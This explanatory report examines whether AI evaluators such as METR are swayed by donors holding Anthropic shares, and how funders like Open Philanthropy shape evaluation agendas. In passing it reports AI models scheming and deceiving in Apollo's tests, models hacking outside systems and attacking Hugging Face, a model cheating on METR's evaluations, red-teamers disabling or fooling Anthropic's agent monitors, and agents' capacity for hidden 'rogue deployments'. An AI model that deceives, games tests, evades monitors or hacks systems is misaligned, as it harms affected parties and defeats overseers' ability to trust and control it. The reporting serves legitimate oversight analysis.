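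A definition of financial interest that counted every shareholder would include nearly every funder. An ordinary American stock fund owns Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, so the endowments of foundations such as Pew and Packard probably have some exposure to AI developers too. A donor's stake matters more when it is a large part of the donor's wealth and the donor supplies a large part of an evaluator's budget. Coefficient Giving clearly supplies a large part of Epoch AI's budget. Its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have roughly $20 billion, and their Anthropic stake is worth between $4 billion and $12 billion, so whether it is a large part of their wealth depends on where in that range it falls.

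### The OpenAI grant and Holden Karnofsky

Open Philanthropy's tie to OpenAI was a grant of $30 million over three years, which Good Ventures made in 2017. OpenAI was a nonprofit then, so the grant bought no shares, and neither Good Ventures nor the couple who founded it owns a stake in OpenAI now.

The grant gave Open Philanthropy influence at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it wanted to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Both the grant and his term had ended before METR's first listed evaluation in 2023, so neither gave Open Philanthropy a financial interest in how OpenAI's models did on METR's tests.

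Karnofsky's household interest is more substantial. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, who previously worked at OpenAI. An older METR web page, *Holden Karnofsky*, describes him as both an unpaid adviser to METR and director of AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, a major funder. It also discloses that he had a financial interest, through his wife, in Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which METR tested.

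That page is out of date. Fortune reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, describes him as working at Anthropic, where he led the development of the latest version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models.

Daniela Amodei held 241,408,940 shares on September 30, 2026, including some stock options, according to the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the November 23 closing price of $87.64, they were worth about $21 billion. She has pledged to give away 80% of her stake, which would leave the household about $4 billion at that price.

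### The Anthropic money still to come

Anthropic, its founders and its employees have promised to donate far more than is currently spent on AI safety, but almost none of this money has reached charities yet.

Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, and each has pledged to donate 80% of their shares. Together, the pledges were worth $112 billion at the $83 offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Transformer had estimated them at $37.8 billion in March 2026, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion. If the founders gave 1% of the pledged amount to AI safety over ten years, that would add about $112 million a year, equal to 15% to 25% of all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024, based on Coefficient Giving's estimates.

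But in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic described its founders' pledges as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. The timing, recipients and amounts of the donations are undecided. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that the founders could use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or something else. They can't sell their shares freely for up to a year after the offering, though some could become available after about 180 days.

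A founder of Anthropic could donate 98% of their stake and still help control the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, owned by a company the founders organized, with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally but no claim on profits. A founder keeps a say in how that share is voted by retaining 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the offering. A separate trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board.

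About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a share-donation program, in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in about $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, money may stay in donor-advised funds for years, because the funds have no annual payout requirement.

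The third source is Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, to which the company contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total. These were worth about $74 billion at the November 23 price. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a set baseline. A wholly owned Anthropic subsidiary holds the shares, so if the fund paid an evaluator, the money would come from a developer, even if the purpose were charitable. Anthropic says the fund could support nonprofits or distribute money directly to particular groups of people. It hasn't announced a timetable for payments or explained in detail how it will govern the fund.

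Little of this funding is aimed at evaluators so far. Anthropic's other recent commitments include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Karnofsky noted that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might review Anthropic's safety claims. He led the development of the policy that requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. An evaluator that received cash from Anthropic employees would meet that requirement on a narrow reading, because it would own no shares, but its donors' ability to keep giving would still depend on Anthropic's share price. An evaluator that kept donated Anthropic shares would own part of a company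 it tests.

METR says it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, which covers Anthropic's founders while they work there. The rule doesn't mention shareholders who aren't employees, such as Tallinn, and it's unclear how it applies to pooled funds. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, expects advisers such as Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation to receive some of the Anthropic employees' donations. METR already lists Longview's pooled funds and Astralis among its supporters. If an Anthropic employee gave to a Longview fund and its managers later chose to fund METR, some of the employee's money would reach METR even though the employee didn't direct the grant.

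Epoch AI has less reason to refuse such gifts, since it already does paid work for developers.

### How much equity-linked money has reached METR?

Only two sums with a known link to a shareholder in an AI developer can be traced towards METR. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reportedly gave up to $752,000 in total, and Open Philanthropy gave $1,515,000 in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organization. METR says the Open Philanthropy grant stayed separate from its work.

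| METR's money | Total | The fund's $752,000 as a share | With the 2022 grant added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions recorded in 2024 | $13.6M | 5.5% | 16.7% |
| Commitments raised in six months of 2026 | $71M | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Both | $84.6M | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The bottom row is the fairest comparison, because some of the money in the two sums arrived outside 2024. It leaves out everything METR raised in 2025, which would lower both percentages. The $752,000 is also a maximum.

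Whether to count the 2022 grant depends on what "separate" means. If the grant paid only for the Alignment Research Center's own research, METR never spent it, though it could have helped METR indirectly by freeing up other money. Even with the whole grant included, the traceable share is under 3%.

The only documented payment toward METR through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving is a 2022 grant to METR's parent, made two years before METR's first full year as an independent organization. This falls far short of supporting the claim, which spread widely online in September 2026, that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares pay for METR through those two funders.

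But the traceable share is a minimum, because most of METR's donors haven't disclosed what they gave. For example, a $5 million gift from Schmidt Sciences would raise the equity-linked share of the $84.6 million from 0.9% to 6.8%, if Schmidt still has his Anthropic shares. The Jane Street donors could also change the share, by an amount anywhere from trivial to large.

Even a complete list of a pooled fund's donors wouldn't show whose money went to which grantee. Suppose a fund collects $20 million, including $5 million from someone with shares in a developer, and then grants METR $2 million. You could count a quarter of the grant, $500,000, as equity-linked. You could also count none of it, because the other donors' $15 million would have covered it, or all of it, if the shareholder joined the fund because it supports METR. For METR's grants from Longview or Effektiv Spenden, the accounts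 can't show which count is right.

The biggest gap in the funding record is which Audacious Project donors paid for its roughly $17 million to METR, more than 20 times the reported maximum from Tallinn's fund. One of the members METR has named, MacKenzie Scott, made her fortune from Amazon, which builds AI models and has worked with METR on risk assessments. Another, the Gates Foundation, has joined Anthropic in committing $200 million to health and farming programs that use Anthropic's models, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). That partnership gives the foundation no shares. If Scott paid for a large part of the $17 million, she would be METR's biggest donor with equity ties to an AI developer, and the debate about Anthropic's investors would have missed her.

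## Could funders' stakes bias an evaluator's findings, and is there evidence that they have?

Nobody has produced evidence that a donor's shares changed an evaluator's findings. Most of the accusations concern METR, which has publicly criticized Anthropic's safety arguments several times, most recently in the month of Anthropic's stock-market debut. But METR's record is too short to rule out a modest bias like the one medical researchers found when they measured how funding affects drug trials.

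### How a donor's shares could affect a report

A donor's shares can bias a report only if the donor would gain from a favorable finding, and the evaluator knows this and needs the donor's money. The finding also has to leave enough room for judgment that someone could soften it without making anything up.

On paper, a small change in the value of a funder's stake can exceed an evaluator's annual contributions. Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and Tuna donated at most 0.8% of Anthropic. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Protos, so a 0.8% stake was worth about $7.7 billion. A report that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% would have cost the couple's charity about $77 million, nearly six times METR's 2024 contributions. If the stake is closer to Forbes' other estimate of 0.27%, the loss would be about $26 million, still almost twice METR's 2024 contributions.

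The 1% drop is only an illustration, because nobody knows how far an evaluator's report would move Anthropic's value. The loss would fall on the couple's charity, not on them. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. At that rate, losing $77 million would cut the charity's giving by about $3.9 million a year. An evaluator that received 1% of the giving would lose about $39,000 a year, which is hardly worth risking its reputation for. It could lose much more by annoying the funder, who could stop the whole grant.

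Coefficient Giving pays for safety work because it thinks advanced AI could be dangerous, so a harsh report might not annoy it. A donor who cared only about Anthropic's share price could choose not to pay anyone to look for problems. But a friendly evaluator may be worth more to a company than no evaluator, because its approval reassures customers and regulators. Moskovitz could want that if he hoped to have more money for his causes later, though that motive is indirect. Tallinn's would be more direct, because he keeps any gains, but the fund that gets most of its money from him has reportedly supplied only a small part of METR's money.

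An evaluator can easily learn about funders' stakes, since the press has reported who invested in Anthropic. Even without an order from anyone, an employee may wonder what a donor would like to read. Pooled funds make this less likely because they can hide a donor's identity from the evaluator as well as from outsiders.

Epoch AI is the evaluator that most clearly depends on one funder, with about 96% of its listed donations coming from Coefficient Giving. But it mainly publishes benchmark scores and data, and other people who run the same benchmark can notice a score that looks wrong. METR's findings depend much more on judgment. Its estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed more than twentyfold depending on how it counted cheating, so an evaluator that wanted to please someone could have chosen from very different results. However, METR names seventeen donors, and the known payments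 from equity-linked ones are small.

Apollo Research probably came closest to meeting all four conditions in its early years. Open Philanthropy's start-up grant was probably a large part of its first budget, Moskovitz's shares were still outside the nonprofit vehicle, and deciding whether a model is being deceptive takes a lot of judgment. In May 2025, a few months after the couple moved the shares, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of the model, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic released a later version. This is one case, but an evaluator protecting its funder's investment is unlikely to have given that advice.

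### Which way would the interest push?

The most obvious worry is that an evaluator would go easy on a company its funder partly owns. It could also be harsh on that company's rivals, or exaggerate how powerful AI is in general. A finding that AI could transform the economy can alarm regulators, but it can also make the company more valuable to investors.

This makes the accusation hard to test. If a mild report on Anthropic, a harsh report on OpenAI and an alarming report on everybody are all evidence of bias, then no report METR could publish would count in its favor. Moskovitz's possible Meta shares make it harder still, because harsh reports on Anthropic's rivals might cost him money on those shares.

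The version of the accusation that spread in September 2026 can be fairly tested because it implies a pattern that could turn out to be absent. If it were true, METR would make AI look frightening and Anthropic look safe, and would treat other developers worse than Anthropic.

### The September 2026 dispute

In early September, Anthropic announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into outside systems, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the industry to slow down. He proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", named METR as an example, and committed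 Anthropic to doing this immediately. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Two days later, Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) argued that METR depends on the growth of more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock. In his account, the stock makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio, Good Ventures pays for the groups that fund METR, and METR therefore can't afford to let Anthropic fail. He also claimed that the same money pays for journalism that frightens people about AI, which creates demand for METR's services. He wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. The post soon had nearly 5 million views, according to Protos, which said it hadn't verified the claims.

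The New York Post focused instead on personal ties, including that Amodei had once shared a house with Paul Christiano, who led the research center where METR began. Infobae reported that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, also questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's staff and investors. The same article noted that there is no evidence that METR takes instructions from Anthropic.

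The most careful criticism, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), was published on September 16. Gyges called the funding argument "tricky" and put more weight on friendships between METR and Anthropic staff. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges also argued that free tokens, the units of model use that developers sell, are a form of payment. METR could in theory have resold its tokens for millions of dollars, though Gyges was sure it never would. Anthropic could also remove METR at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its regulator.

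Moskovitz replied that he got no personal benefit from the shares, and Berger replied that Coefficient Giving hadn't received them. Both replies answer the charge of personal enrichment better than they answer Bass's argument that the charity's wealth affects the groups it supports. METR has said publicly that it has never taken payment for assessments that identify a company and that it tries to have a broad, independent set of funders.

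Bass's figures are weaker than they look because he treated Forbes' upper limit as the size of the holding. Even that limit, $7.7 billion, would be about 43% of Good Ventures' portfolio if its other assets were worth the $10.1 billion in its latest available filing. At Anthropic's November stock-market valuation, the maximum stake would be slightly more than half of the portfolio, so he could turn out to be right about that later. He would still need to show that the money reaches METR.

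Gyges writes that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program at the research institute RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. If that is right, it matters more than anything in Bass's post, because it would raise the traceable equity-linked share of METR's $84.6 million from under 3% to between 13% and 15%, depending on whether you count the 2022 grant to METR's parent organization. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected RAND to pass the money to METR, but admits having no proof.

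| Claim | What is documented | What critics infer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shares pay for METR | Moskovitz and Tuna donated shares to a nonprofit vehicle, and Open Philanthropy funded METR's parent in 2022 | That gains on the shares reach METR |
| Coefficient Giving pays METR through RAND | Gyges reports $10 million from a RAND program | That Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | Anthropic gives METR free access and tokens | That these buy favorable findings |
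| METR can't let Anthropic fail | Some of METR's donors have owned Anthropic shares | That METR couldn't survive without them |

The last inference is doubtful. METR's donors also include Pew and Packard, whose fortunes came from oil and computers long before Anthropic existed.

### Employee-level access

Despite the dispute, Anthropic went ahead with the plan on October 15, giving six METR employees office space, company hardware, and access to internal tools roughly comparable to what its own risk assessors have, CNA reported. They can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how it builds its models. METR can say publicly that it thinks Anthropic has removed too much, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants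 s’installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, a standard METR meets. Anthropic's explanation of independence also covers financial and operational dependence on the company, but Bass's complaint was about METR's donors. The agreement does more to address a different risk, that Anthropic might suppress a finding. Anthropic can end the access, though, so Gyges's objection still applies.

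### What METR has said about Anthropic

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report was awkward for its independence because Holden Karnofsky, one of the report's four main authors, had been an unpaid adviser to METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the models themselves that contribute to a later catastrophe.

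METR agreed, but not with all the reasoning. Its main objection, in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), was that Opus 4 could be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal. A model might act on a bad goal without stating it in the written reasoning that monitors read. METR thought this unlikely, and the objection lowered its confidence only slightly.

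An earlier draft of that review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR says Anthropic fixed many of the problems in its report before publication. Anthropic could also have persuaded METR to drop some of the issues, and we can't tell from the totals alone which happened.

METR dealt with this better when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published reviews of both the original report and Anthropic's revised version, and told readers to rely on the first review. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It also worried that the model might have behaved well in tests partly because it recognized that it was being tested. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus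 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

In May, METR was harsher about the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) wrote that the report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. In its updated review, after Anthropic had planned changes, METR still judged the report's support inadequate.

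METR also complained in May that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all of the research, and by November this was the main issue. In its public August report, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and the comment that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

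In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published the review on November 5, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

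The timing weighs against the idea that METR goes easy on Anthropic. An evaluator protecting Anthropic's investors could have accepted "less than two" without attracting attention, since 1.97 is less than two. The timing does little to disprove the idea that METR exaggerates how powerful AI is. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and some investors probably welcomed that estimate.

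Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The twofold estimate had a range of about 1.3 to 3, as thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and METR's staff didn't all agree. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced his defense that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

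In all four of these reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. A biased evaluator would have agreed, but so would an honest one if the risk really was low, so METR's disagreements over the evidence are more informative than this agreement. They show that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic by criticizing its reasoning, but not that it would contradict Anthropic if it thought a model was too dangerous to release. METR hasn't publicly faced that choice in any of these reviews.

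### Does METR treat OpenAI differently?

If METR favored Anthropic, it should be harder on OpenAI. The closest comparison is between two tests of the systems each company uses to catch misbehavior by its own AI agents. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both tests found new vulnerabilities.

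METR didn't play down the Anthropic result. Its *Progress Report* (2026) told donors that the researcher had disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. It added the reassuring qualification that Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models generally have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so they would find it much harder to do the same.

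METR's verdicts on the two companies' models also look similar. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, despite the cheating. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, it concluded that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). It had OpenAI fill in a checklist confirming the assumptions behind the evaluation, and used a similar checklist with Anthropic a few months later.

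METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Google and OpenAI together with Anthropic, which Moskovitz's charity partly owns, and Meta, which he co-founded. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. These conclusions are alarming about AI, as Bass would predict, but they apply to the four companies as a group and don't make Anthropic look safer than its rivals.

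These comparisons have limits. METR mostly tests OpenAI's models before release and mostly reviews Anthropic's written arguments, so its complaints about the two companies naturally differ. The complaints also depend on what each company allows. METR's Sato commented that OpenAI's cuts to the GPT-5 report had no effect on METR's conclusions or tone. Anthropic's cuts in November, however, covered most of the best evidence. A better comparison would be between METR's investigation of the four Anthropic hacking incidents and its work on a similar case, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The questions in both are nearly the same: what the agents did, why, and what the company missed.

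Britain's AI Security Institute offers another check, because taxpayers fund it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. In March 2025, METR had estimated a doubling time of about seven months for software tasks. The tasks were different and the trend has since sped up, but METR's early figure doesn't look exaggerated to please AI investors. This comparison can't show whether METR favors one developer, since both estimates combine models from several. The institute also isn't completely separate from METR, which describes it as a partner.

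### What funding bias looks like in medicine

Medical researchers can measure funding bias because drug companies pay for thousands of trials and other people run trials of similar drugs. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined the results of 75 papers on this subject in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence. The review found that studies paid for by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to report favorable results on whether a product worked, and 34% more likely to reach favorable overall conclusions. If half of independent trials reported favorable results for a drug, a 27% increase would mean that about 64 in every 100 company-funded trials did.

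The company-funded studies did as well as the others on standard measures such as how they assigned patients to treatments, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often. A company can also compare its drug with a weak alternative or choose a flattering outcome to measure while reporting every number correctly, so a reader checking one trial for errors might find none.

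The same is true of METR's reports, and there are far too few of them for the statistical approach. If evaluators with equity-linked donors reached favorable verdicts 64% of the time and others did so 50% of the time, you would need about 200 reports from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The whole field has published far fewer reviews of developers' risk reports than that. METR's criticisms of Anthropic make a large, crude bias unlikely, but a bias as big as the one in medicine could easily go unnoticed.

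A foundation with shares in an AI company probably has less influence over an evaluator's findings than a drug company has over a trial's, though. A drug company often designs the trial, owns the data, helps write the paper and keeps the profit if the drug succeeds. Moskovitz and Tuna's charity owns less than 1% of Anthropic. If a bad report cost Anthropic's shareholders $10 billion, the charity would lose at most $80 million. Nobody has shown that Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving designs METR's tests, sees its data first or edits its reports.

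Anthropic is much closer to the drug company in this comparison. It decides what METR can see and has removed evidence from METR's reports. It also pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, to work inside the company. Anthropic has said that money from a shared pool or from governments would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

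## Do funders decide what gets evaluated?

Funders influence which questions researchers study, and Open Philanthropy is the clearest case. In 2023 it published a description of the AI tests it wanted, then spent $25 million on them. By early 2025, British and American government testers were using some of the results. But funders' choices explain only part of the neglect of other subjects, such as bias, energy use and the AI systems that governments in poorer countries already run.

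A funder can shape an agenda in four ways without changing any results. It can publish a call for proposals that names the questions. It can choose some applicants over others. Applicants can guess what the funder likes and propose that, and the funder may never learn what they would rather have studied. Finally, it can pay for a new organization whose founders already have a subject in mind, and that organization may work on the subject for years. Calls for proposals leave the best public record. Funders rarely publish their rejections, and there is no list of the proposals that people decided not to write.

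### The 2023 call

Open Philanthropy announced two calls for proposals on the same day in November 2023. The larger one was for benchmarks of AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to take actions such as running code or browsing the web. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether agents would soon be able to replace people in common professions, cause destruction on a huge scale, or greatly speed up research, especially research on AI. The hardest tasks were supposed to take a human expert at least a few hours. Grants would range from $300,000 to $3 million.

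Open Philanthropy said its call for proposals was meant to settle a disagreement about AI agents. Some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at nearly everything within five to twenty years, others thought this was hype, and existing benchmarks couldn't show who was right. Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which a high score would worry a skeptic and a low score would reassure a worried expert. The call therefore determined which question the tests would address, without favoring either answer.

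The call for proposals also excluded tests of a model's alignment, values, ethics or fairness, and tests of whether an agent refuses harmful requests.

The forum post *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting* describes the second call as covering studies of AI's wider effects, such as randomized trials of whether AI makes workers more productive and polls on how people use it. Open Philanthropy closed that call in May 2024 after about $2 million in grants. It closed the benchmark call in July after $25 million, so benchmarks got about 93% of the combined money. This split isn't a direct measure of Open Philanthropy's priorities, since benchmarks may have attracted more proposals or more expensive ones.

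Records for six of the benchmark grants, all paid by Good Ventures, show what the money funded. The records for Stanford, New York University, the Center for Open Science and Karthik Narasimhan's project at Princeton come from Good Ventures, and those for Carnegie Mellon and Arvind Narayanan's project at Princeton come from Open Philanthropy.

| Recipient | Amount | What the benchmark would test |
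|---|---|---|
| Stanford | $2,937,000 | Cyberattacks |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Evaluating, replicating and conducting scientific research |
| Princeton (Narasimhan) | $1,045,620 | Software engineering |
| Princeton (Narayanan) | $863,143 | AI research and development |
| Carnegie Mellon | $547,452 | Web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants |

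These add up to about $9.2 million, or 37% of the call, and a little over half of that went to the two cyber projects.

Choosing these applicants annoyed some people who were more worried about AI than Open Philanthropy seemed to be. A July 2024 forum post, *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, complained that at least two of the grants went to professors who build agents, and so might help make AI more capable. Open Philanthropy had considered the risk that good benchmarks would speed up dangerous AI and decided the benefits were larger. Its choices suggest it was looking for people who could build good tests of agents, whatever they thought about AI's dangers.

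The British and American government institutes soon used two of the benchmarks, LAB-Bench (biology research) and Cybench (cybersecurity), to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institutes chose the tests themselves, but only from those that somebody had already paid for.

Donors matter here because building a good benchmark isn't very profitable. In the simple economic model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark is worth V to society, and its maker captures only a fraction of that value, α. Society would want the maker to keep improving the benchmark until the last dollar spent added just one dollar to V. The maker stops sooner, when the last dollar adds one dollar to αV. If α is 0.2, the maker stops when another dollar would still add about five dollars to V. The paper assumes that α is below 1 and doesn't measure it, but the assumption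 is plausible, since anyone can read a published score for free. Esposito and Zhang also argue that whoever controls the benchmarks gains power over the public story of AI progress. A donor who fills the funding gap gets some of that power too.

### The 2025 call

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy opened a second call, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It was narrower about subject. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* asked for agent benchmarks that bore directly on global catastrophic risks, meaning harms that could threaten billions of lives. It listed four abilities:

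- doing AI research
- adapting to unfamiliar, hostile environments
- undermining human oversight, for example by scheming or persuasion
- carrying out cyberattacks

Applicants could propose something else if they could describe exactly how it would lead to a catastrophe.

Two other parts of the call were broader. One covered the science of evaluation, including how easily someone could train a model to deliberately do badly on a test. The other covered ways to let outsiders examine models that developers keep under tight security. A grant for secure access could help someone testing for bias as much as someone testing for bioweapons risks.

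Open Philanthropy stopped taking applications for its second call in April 2025. It hasn't published a total or a list of grants on the call's page, so it's unclear whether this call was bigger than the first or how the money was split among its three parts.

Open Philanthropy's application process gave people a reason to guess what it wanted to fund. Applicants started with a form meant to take no more than an hour, and most of those rejected at that stage would get no feedback, so they couldn't tell whether Open Philanthropy disliked the subject or the plan. The safest response would be to choose a subject from its list next time. Open Philanthropy also linked to examples it admired, including FrontierMath, Cybench and METR's RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. These examples help applicants, but they probably make proposals more alike. There's no direct evidence of how many people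 changed their plans.

Evaluators also influenced Open Philanthropy. Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who founded the research center where METR began, commented on a draft of the 2023 call. The call used METR's tasks as an example of eligible work and recommended METR's format for writing tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, is married to Christiano, as Open Philanthropy disclosed in a footnote. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, commented on a draft of the 2025 call. An evaluator's work may therefore match a funder's list because the evaluator helped shape the list.

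When Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* announced the second call, one commenter objected that the list wasn't worth funding. The commenter argued that evaluations feed into company safety frameworks that are only "safety-washing", and that tests like Cybench couldn't lead to any useful decision. Open Philanthropy replied that companies weren't the main audience and that voluntary frameworks shouldn't govern AI in the long term.

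### A grant to a critic

Narayanan's grant is the best evidence that Open Philanthropy does not fund only people who agree with it. He co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, which argues that people often overestimate what AI can do. Open Philanthropy mentioned the book in its newsletter when it described him as a grantee, and it promoted a conversation between him and Cotra.

His group has continued to publish skeptical results with the same funder's support. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), funded by Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

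The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative findings as important, and kept pursuing approaches that their own AI reviewers had repeatedly rejected. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The group repeated one of the experiments with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar failures, though that model used up its money in about two days.

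The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. It also left out Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's ability to do AI research. Still, the study's results wouldn't have pleased a funder that wanted frightening findings about AI.

The question matched the funder's interests, though. Kirgis and colleagues studied AI that does AI research, which both calls put near the top of their lists. A funder can be open to any answer and still have a lot of influence over what people argue about.

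Narayanan's group may well have studied this anyway. Its *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, and the acknowledgments list Princeton and OpenAI for computing support but don't mention Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also helped fund *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which is about measuring whether agents are dependable, a question that matters to any business using one. This looks more like a funder backing a group it respects than dictating its research.

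### Evaluations against other safety research

The calls also shifted funding within AI safety toward evaluations. Late in 2024, an outside analyst sorted the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database by subject, found about $28 million for technical AI safety that year, and classed 68% of it as evaluations and benchmarking. Grants for other technical safety work, such as making models more robust or working out how they reach their answers, had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

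The analyst spent a few hours on the work, judged most grants by their names alone, and admitted that there were errors. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the 2024 figures weren't comparable with earlier ones because the year had two months left and the website didn't yet show some approved grants. Grants for training new researchers also came from a separate budget that the analysis didn't include. But the employee agreed with most of the analysis, and said that much of the past year's technical safety grantmaking had gone to evaluation projects from the 2023 call.

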